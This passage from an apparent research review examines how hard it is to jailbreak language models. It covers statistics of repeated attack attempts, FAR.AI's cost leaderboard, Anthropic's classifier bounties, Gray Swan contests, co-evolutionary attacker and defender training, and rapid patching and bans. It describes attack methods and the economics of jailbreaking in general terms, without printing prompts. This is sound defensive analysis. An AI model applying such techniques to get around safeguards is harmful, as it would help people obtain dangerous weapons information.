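The curves can also cross. With a small budget, PAIR did better against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, than against the original. But after ten queries, it had succeeded 75% of the time against the safety-trained version and 98% of the time against the original. The extra training also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose attack success rate rose from 36% to 67%. On the same safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk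 on harassment as on cybercrime.

Some differences in compute reflect model size rather than better defenses. GCG needed 20 times as much compute against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion, but each step of the search takes more compute on a larger model. The absolute figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. By that formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge, at about 2,000 tokens, should take 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals in the table. Comparisons between models of the same size are probably more reliable than the totals. The study covers only existing attacks with at most ten queries, and no closed frontier models.

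### Success over repeated attempts

When an attacker simply keeps trying, the shape of the curve depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty. The earlier formula for N tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, gives the ASR only if every goal has the same chance p. Real goals vary, so the calculation has to average over them. A convenient choice is to assume that the goals' chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a mean of α/(α + β). The average then has an exact form:

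ASR after N tries = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. The next table compares two sets of goals that both have a mean chance of 1% per try. In the first, every goal has that same chance. In the second, α is 0.5 and β is 49.5, so a few goals are fairly easy but half have a chance below about 0.5%.

| Tries per goal | All goals alike | Goals vary (α = 0.5, β = 49.5) |
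|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 78% |

Attackers reach the easy goals early, so later tries go to the hard ones. When the number of tries N is large, the share of goals not yet reached is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so when α is 0.5 an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share. Reaching 90% of goals takes about 230 tries per goal in the first set and about 4,900 in the second, although both sets would get the same score on a single-try test.

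*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If all goals were equally hard to achieve, a 1.4% chance per attempt would mean about a 76% chance of at least one break in 100 independent tries. With an α of 0.15, that chance would be only about 30%.

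Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate the curve without running thousands of tries. The tester makes n tries at each goal, finds the α and β that best fit the number of successes per goal, and extrapolates from the ASR already measured:

ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

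The researchers checked this against 10,000 actual tries at each of 159 HarmBench goals, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. They predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per goal, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Simply assuming that each goal's observed success rate was its true rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, and it tended to underestimate the risk. A Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge.

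Turning the formula around gives a measure called Budget@τ, the number of tries per goal needed to reach an ASR of τ:

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR after n tries) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues predicted how many tries an attacker would need to reach an ASR of 95%. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, so the errors ranged from 4% to 19%. However, the predictions were based on 200 tries per goal, so none extrapolated much beyond twice the measured range.

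In the same experiments, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random changes to letters and capitals on the first try against GPT-4.1 mini. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. The suffix attack had a much smaller α (0.16 compared with 0.37). The paper's formula and this result both imply that risk grows slowly with more tries when α is small, although the paper's text describes a small α as a sign of rapid growth.

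Three assumptions limit how far anyone should extrapolate. First, under a Beta distribution no goal is impossible, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a defense reliably blocks some share of goals, the actual curve levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. Second, the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts one failure in 1,000 as a success, independently each time, the measured ASR will be 63% after 1,000 tries against a defense that nobody has broken. Third, the formula describes an attacker who repeats the same random process. An attacker who learns from each failure could raise the ASR faster, as the attackers with memory did in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

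### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, has reported the cost in dollars of breaking several leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add something to an attack, such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

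The researchers tested 1,500 of these attacks in July 2026. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work. The goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 goals in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on 8 goals per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half.

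| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are the amounts spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker might stop at the first one, so Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, screening each on 8 samples and confirming the promising ones on about 100. That attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the screening step, the costs would be $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models by cost stayed the same under every setting the researchers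 tried, but the ranking of the domains changed. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains for the one-at-a-time attacker.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says Grok's $58 attack worked in every domain tested. One likely reason for the biology result is that the companies' filters blocked most biological requests before the model answered, even without a jailbreak. Another is that the automated judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, according to a human check. At that rate, an attack that worked on every goal would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Across all domains the judge missed 23.6% of successes, so an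 attack would typically have to succeed on about 98% of goals to reach 75%.

### What the $14,000 lower bound means

A search that finds no universal attack still gives an upper bound on how common such attacks are. If a share r of all candidates are universal, the chance that n random candidates include none is about e^(−nr), which drops to 5% when nr is about 3 (the "rule of three"). After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 are universal, so a random search would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing a candidate gives the lower bound on the cost of that search, which Timm and colleagues put at $14,200.

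The $14,200 figure is a bound on the average cost. If 3 candidates in 1,000 were universal, an attacker who spent a tenth of the average would still have about a 10% chance of finding one. The same figure applies to Claude Fable 5, to GPT-5.6 Sol, and to Grok and Gemini in biology, but that doesn't mean these defenses are equally strong. The bound could also be too high if the judge missed some successes.

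The most important restriction is that Timm and colleagues excluded every method that searches against the target, such as GCG, because running a separate search for every model and goal would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. The bound therefore holds only for random combinations of these 67 techniques. An adaptive attacker might break Fable 5 for much less than $14,000 or fail after spending much more, and the leaderboard provides no evidence either way. In the red-team study of Fable 5 described earlier, adaptive tree search succeeded far more often than disguised requests did, which gives reason for caution.

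Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert-guided attacks exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones. But both sets of attacks came from the same 67 techniques, and the red-teamer did not adjust the attacks to either model. Because neither search was adaptive, the correlation cannot show that an adaptive attacker would find the same domains or models weakest.

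### Choosing a unit of effort

Counting queries is a natural way to measure effort when the target is a hosted service, because each query gives the company a chance to notice the attack and close the account. Query counts are less useful for comparing attack methods, since one query might replay a stored prompt while another follows hours of computation on the attacker's own machine.

Compute is a suitable measure of effort for attackers who search on their own hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer it because it does not depend on the type of chip and a tester can convert it into energy, time or money. The conversion works less well for a hosted model, because outsiders usually don't know how many parameters the model has, and the attacker pays the company's price per token, whatever the model costs to run.

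Money is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain, but a dollar figure can fall without any change in the defense if the company cuts its prices. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has a toolkit, so its figures leave out the labor of building one. It says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not the attack's market price.

For attacks that rely on human ingenuity, expert hours may be the best unit. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies gives 5 hours for a jailbreak that elicits help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. But some people may achieve far more in an hour than others. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, about 94% of people who made 100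 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, did. Some may have given up early or concentrated on harder models, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap.

The cost per person also depends on how many people use the jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak costs $278 to find and a thousand people copy it before the company blocks it, the cost is about 28 cents each. Testers should therefore report the cost of finding a jailbreak separately from the cost of reusing it. Recording queries, tokens and working hours separately would also let readers calculate the cost for the kind of attacker that concerns them.

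### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A jailbreak that takes little effort is still of little use to an attacker if the answers are wrong. Elaborate attacks could cause wrong answers, because the model has to decode a disguised request or keep up a role while it works on the problem. Timm and colleagues allowed only one encoding or similar transformation per attack, since chaining several tended to produce prompts the model could not understand.

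The judge for their leaderboard checked whether an answer was detailed, relevant and contained enough of the expected information, but not whether it was accurate. The researchers had compiled the expected information from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a confident but mistaken answer could count as a success. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreaking makes models less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". They also cite a more recent paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the effect disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers cannot rely on it for safety. They doubt that the effect would change their comparison, because they found many more jailbreaks for some models than for others. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the cost of getting a *correct* harmful answer could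 still be higher than $58.

Testers could estimate how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy by giving the model harmless technical problems with known answers, first plainly and then inside the jailbreak. If a jailbreak gets a response on 75% of goals but only 60% of those responses are accurate, the attacker gets a usable answer on 45% of goals. An expert might spot the errors and use extra queries to try again, but a novice might act on a wrong answer without realizing it.

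Some proposals would rate jailbreaks on more than effort. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by how much capability they provide, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

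## Tests in which the attackers keep working

Most of the tests described so far end when a prepared set of attacks or a small budget runs out. Developers can instead pay people to keep attacking a working system for weeks or months. They can also train attacking and defending models against each other, so that each has to adapt to the other's latest changes.

### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed records of people making such attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, the predecessors of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. To build these classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained an input filter and an output filter on the examples.

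*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find a single technique that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the technique got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in total. It also told participants how the defense was designed and, for most of the program, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

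None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as those from the model without safeguards. The defense was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal because a technique that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they were most concerned about novices, who would need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Someone with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But attackers can share techniques. Four reports met the half-detail standard on even the hardest question, so participants who pooled their techniques could have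 answered all ten.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then built classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of transforming the prompts got the model to answer all ten test questions.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, members of the public tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal, another borderline because its user had to feed the model parts of the previous answer,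 and the other two not universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but it came from this demonstration.

Participants in the earlier bounty found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of work, but the numbers are too small to establish that the prototype was stronger. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, participants would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The questions, rules and classifiers also differed between the two tests.

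That calculation is possible only because Anthropic estimated the effort. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time when each participant used the system, then calibrated the total using surveys of how long people had worked. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reports may have inflated it. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours suggests a rate of at most about one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 if the true effort was at the bottom of the interval. This limit can't be calculated for a contest that reports no breaks but doesn't report the hours spent, since hardly anyone may have tried.

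### Later rounds

When an invite-only bounty ended in May 2025, Anthropic kept the attacks going by moving the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four successive systems. In this table, a "serious break" is a technique that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

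| System | Queries | Serious breaks | Serious breaks per million queries | Techniques that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probes, followed by a combination of probes and a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

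The first row shows the design that survived the original bounty, now with thresholds that blocked far fewer harmless requests. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. The only universal jailbreak found for the second system took 100 hours.

The fall from 18.7 to 5.1 is encouraging but statistically weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rules also changed from the third system on. Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, paid less for techniques that answered fewer questions, and gave participants practice questions with grading criteria. These changes should have helped people find universal jailbreaks. But queries also stopped using up participants' credits, which may have encouraged them to send more and so lowered the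 rate of breaks per query.

The zero for the third system needs the most caution because expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants in the bounty had submitted 569,000 queries without finding one.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan has run public contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalls that every developer's models were relatively easy to jailbreak in the first contest. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. These are his recollections, and they don't include how many people were working on each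 model.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a contest to attack agents with prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without their guardrails, for vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

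Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than chatting with a model. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. A lower break rate in a later contest could therefore mean that defenses had improved or that fewer good attackers took part. Including an unchanged older model in every contest would help distinguish these explanations, because a drop in successful attacks on that model could not come from a better defense.

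### How prizes, access and feedback shape the result

Contestants aim for whatever wins the prize. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer earned full credit if it had half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a more powerful attack. Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants attacked the evaluation because it was weaker than the classifiers. A high score may therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker got.

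Human attackers can also find faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a break of the classifier, though the error would have helped a real attacker just as much.

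The public demonstration gave attackers much faster feedback than the bounty had. They learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining an attack against the same target. Both conditions made the system easier to break than it would have been in normal use. Participants in the prompt injection contest run by Nasr and colleagues had the further advantage of seeing the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

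The effect of money is harder to isolate. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of the demonstration, and the first people to pass every question did so on the sixth. The prizes may have made them work harder, or they may have needed that long anyway.

### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Contests are expensive, and a developer cannot hold one for every small change to a model. An automated alternative comes from evolutionary computing, a field that improves programs through variation and selection. A typical version works like this:

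1. Create a population of attackers and a population of defenders. An attacker could be a prompt template or a model that rewrites harmful requests. A defender could be a filter, a safety instruction or a whole model.
2. Run each attacker against several defenders, and have a judge decide which attacks succeed.
3. Score each attacker by its average success across those defenders. Score each defender by the share of attacks it stops, with a penalty for refusing harmless requests.
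4. Keep the defenders fixed and improve the attackers. Evolutionary methods replace the worst with altered copies of the best, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make its more successful outputs likelier.
5. Keep the attackers fixed and improve the defenders in the same way.
6. Save copies of both sides in an archive, use some of them as extra opponents, and repeat.

Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose adapting a method of this sort from military wargames. They would run every attacker against every defender, because a defender trained against a single rival may learn only that rival's habits. They would also treat blocking attacks and answering harmless requests as separate goals, so developers could choose among several trade-offs.

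Their paper proposes the method but reports no tests on jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the method works for them. Computation is one obstacle, since a single round with 50 attackers and 50 defenders takes 2,500 contests. A wargame simulator can run these with little computation, but each jailbreak attempt needs at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb also point out that the process produces strong jailbreaks, and recommend restricting access to the attackers.

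### Cycling, lost signals and misleading scores

Training can cycle through the same attacks and defenses, as it did for Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer and filter. If the defenders train only on the latest attacks and lose their resistance to older ones, the attackers can go back to those. Each new defender beats the latest attackers, but the defenders are no better overall.

Training can also stall when one side wins every time. If every attack fails, every attacker scores zero, so neither selection nor reinforcement learning can favor a near miss over a hopeless attempt. The defenders stop learning too, because they all have perfect scores.

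The third problem is that a defender's score may rise without any improvement against other attackers. The defender may have learned the patterns of the attacker it trained against, or that attacker may have stopped improving. A flat score is just as hard to interpret because both sides may be improving at the same rate, as the Red Queen hypothesis implies.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed the measurement problem with simulated pursuers and evaders in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). They tested the best individuals of each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations. The biologists' time-shift experiments use the same principle, but a computer can store every generation exactly and repeat any contest.

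Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew trained new players against old opponents as well as current ones. In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), which used the games Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, they saved the best player from each generation in a "hall of fame". New players faced a sample of these, so forgetting an old skill lowered their scores. Rosin and Belew also split the credit for beating an opponent among all the players who could beat it. If only one attacker can get past a particular defender, it receives the full point, but if ten can, each receives a tenth. This keeps players with unusual skills in the population even if they rarely win.

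An archive can also help when training stalls, because attackers that always lose to the current defenders can practice on older, weaker ones. But it cannot add attacks that neither population has invented, so testing against past opponents does not replace testing against outsiders.

### Early systems

An early attempt to use this approach against jailbreaks changed only prompts. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, had one language model revise failed jailbreaks by comparing them with successful ones. Another model used the successful ones to write safety instructions that went in front of the user's message. After ten rounds, these instructions lowered the jailbreak success rate by an average of 7.99% compared with the best existing defense of the same kind.

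The defender had already practiced against at least one of the ten kinds of attack that Zhou and colleagues describe as unseen in their test. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, but the attacks included AutoDAN, a genetic search that their attacker had also used during training.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. The model writes attacks, responds to them and learns from the outcome in both roles. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing, the defender would respond safely to any attack in the game. Real training may never reach that equilibrium. They tested the defender on public safety benchmarks, whose attacks come from outside the training but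 do not adapt to the finished model.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), from Sakana AI and its collaborators, offers cleaner evidence about archives, though it does not involve jailbreaks. A language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model evolves a new program to beat the whole archive of earlier ones. Over many rounds, the new programs became better against human-written programs that were not used in training. Separate runs also converged on similar behavior, which could be a drawback for a developer who wants training to reveal many kinds of jailbreak.

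### Peer Pressure

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, report the most detailed recent results. Their main subject is finding security flaws in code, but they also applied the method to jailbreaks. They trained four attackers and four guards, all variants of one 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker rewrites a harmful request, a guard decides how confident it is that the request should be blocked, and a separate model that never changes answers it. The attacker's reward is

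R = F × (1 − q)

where F is 1 if the request stays on topic and the answer is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The guards' average confidence that the request should be blocked is q, adjusted for how well they also judge the resulting answer. Because q can take any value between 0 and 1, an attack that nearly fools the guards earns more than one they recognize easily.

Two attackers receive the same request and face the same guards. Each learns from the difference between their rewards, which removes the effect of some requests being harder than others. For example, rewards of 0.29 and 0.76 become −0.47 and +0.47. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest member of each population, judged by its results and by how much it differs from the others.

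The method gives no signal when F is 0 for both attackers. Without prior training on example jailbreaks, an attacker met the two conditions for F only 4% of the time, so if the two attackers' results were independent, both would fail in about 92% of rounds. Prior training raised the rate to 41%, but both would still fail in about 35% of rounds.

To test for forgetting, Pahwa and colleagues saved earlier guards and attackers. The table gives the share of the final attacker's prompts that got past each guard and produced a harmful answer.

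| Guard | Final attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| Saved after a quarter of the training | 38.2% |
| Saved after half of the training | 31.5% |
| Trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |
| Final guard | 9.3% |
| WildGuard, an existing guard that took no part in the training | 27.8% |

The final guard still appeared to resist earlier attacks. The attacker saved a quarter of the way through training succeeded against it 5.1% of the time, and the one saved halfway through succeeded 6.4%. Training against a changing attacker also worked better than training against a fixed one. But the new guard had an advantage in the comparison with WildGuard, because it had trained throughout against this attacker and its earlier versions.

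In the main result, ASR fell from 36.0% with no guard to 4.6% with the final guard, compared with 8.9% with WildGuard. With a second judge, it fell from 37.1% to 5.3%. In a separate test, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.1% to 3.8%, so the guard did not lower ASR by blocking everything.

These ASRs come from 1,725 published prompts that Pahwa and colleagues used unchanged. About half of the prompts are harmless, and counting only the harmful ones doubles the ASRs to 72.0% and 9.2%. The guard wasn't trained on these prompts or on another set of harmful goals, on which the ASR fell from 41.5% to 7.2%, so both tests are evidence that it generalizes. But no outside attacker adapted to the finished guard in either test, so the 4.6% is a static ASR, even though adaptive training produced the guard.

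Pahwa and colleagues warn against comparing their result with the fall from 36.5% to 2.3% in *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender together. *MAGIC* changes the model that answers, while *Peer Pressure* puts a guard in front of an unchanged one. The two studies also use different judges and count different prompts. In a harder test in *MAGIC*, where the attacker could spread an attack over several messages, the training reduced the ASR only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

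## What repair and monitoring change

Most adaptive tests keep the defense fixed while attackers work on it. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues could send 800 queries per case without having its account closed, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the week of its public demonstration. A company running a live service can watch for attacks, patch its filters and ban users. Adaptive tests may therefore understate how well a service resists misuse. How much monitoring and repair help depends on how soon the company notices an attack and whether its repair also stops the next one.

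### One cycle of attack and repair

The cycle starts when someone finds a jailbreak. They may report it to the company, post it online or keep it private. If they keep it private, the company has to spot it in its own traffic. Engineers then repair the defense, and attackers look for a variant that gets past the repair.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers find before the developer does. Someone who exploits one quietly may get away with it for a while, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a patch. Because retraining the main model is slow and expensive, a company can respond fastest by retraining a separate filter, which is cheap.

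A patch may block only the wording of an attack. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts, so for their leaderboard they mostly rebuilt published techniques in new wording. Hundreds of these attacks still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed repairing defenses quickly instead of trying to build one that never breaks. The researchers tested this with six kinds of attack on three language models, each behind an input filter. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind, aimed at other harmful goals, and the researchers used these to update the defense.

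The best of the five methods retrained the input filter on the imitations and on harmless requests. With one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the average ASR by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants, such as the same trick with a different cipher. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the imitations, the average ASR across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the filter had the full set.

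Other methods generalized less well. Filters that searched for text patterns cut attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold after one example, but did considerably worse on variants. The researchers chose the variants themselves, and no attacker studied the updated filter to get around it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might be able to exploit that knowledge.

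Their method also assumes that the company can recognize a harmful answer after sending it. Fast repair can then stop the harm from recurring, but it cannot prevent the first harmful answer. They therefore caution against relying on it alone where a single answer could do substantial harm.

### When attackers return

Sangfor now repairs its commercial filter in a similar way. Language models use at least 30 examples of a new threat to write roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff labeled the data by hand. These times are measured from when staff begin confirming the threat, so they exclude any time the attack had already been working.

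Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over. Ming and colleagues also reproduced three published attacks that used the same techniques, to check that the filter had not just learned the quirks of Sangfor's own traffic. Over the six updates, the filter's F1 rose from 75 to 94 on classical Chinese, from 82 to 97 on role-play and from 71 to 92 on mathematical symbols, although these attacks were still fixed.

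The online game Tensor Trust provides evidence about attackers who did come back. Players write instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account and try to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed 12,531 break-ins from July 2023 to February 2024. Owners changed their defense within a week after only 21% of the break-ins, mainly because most owners did not return to the game that week. When they did return, they changed it 78% of the time.

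Attacks that closely resembled the original break-in succeeded 52% of the time before a change to the defense and 22% afterwards, about as often as against other players. Chen and colleagues also compared the drop in success against the repaired defense with the drop against other players' defenses over the same period. The drop against the repaired defense was larger by 47.4 percentage points for the exact text that had caused the break-in, 24.5 points for close variants and 16.5 points for a looser group of variants. Each estimate is based on about 200 break-ins or fewer, but the pattern suggests that protection weakens as attackers move away from the original wording.

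Repairs to software can fail even more often. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which one AI agent repaired vulnerable code and another attacked it again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and got in anyway. Jailbreak repairs may not fail at the same rate, because attackers usually can't read a hosted model's filters and these rounds came from continuing contests. But a developer who checks a repair only by replaying the original attack could likewise miss that another attack still works.

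*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models repeated attack and repair mathematically, assumes that each repair fixes the reported attack and that later updates preserve the fix. But a company can detect an attack without finding an effective patch, and a new version of its defense can fail against an attack that an earlier version stopped, even if that attack is still in the company's test database.

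Improvements can also be limited to one subject. Timm and colleagues' expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

### Closing accounts

A company can ban an attacker without repairing anything. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells them when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the company adds that time to the red-teamers' score for each ban. If getting a new account took two hours and the company would have banned a red-teamer ten times, it would add 20 hours to the time spent finding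 the jailbreak.

Bans may currently add little to an attacker's effort. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, and that resellers make bans easy to evade. He suggests requiring a deposit, perhaps $500, for access to the newest model. This would make repeated bans expensive for attackers without requiring the company to check anyone's identity.

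Companies can also look for groups of similar queries that suggest someone is refining an attack, but *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) describes ways attackers can exploit this grouping.

### What slows repair

Attackers seldom report their own jailbreaks, and researchers who want to report one may have nowhere to send it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

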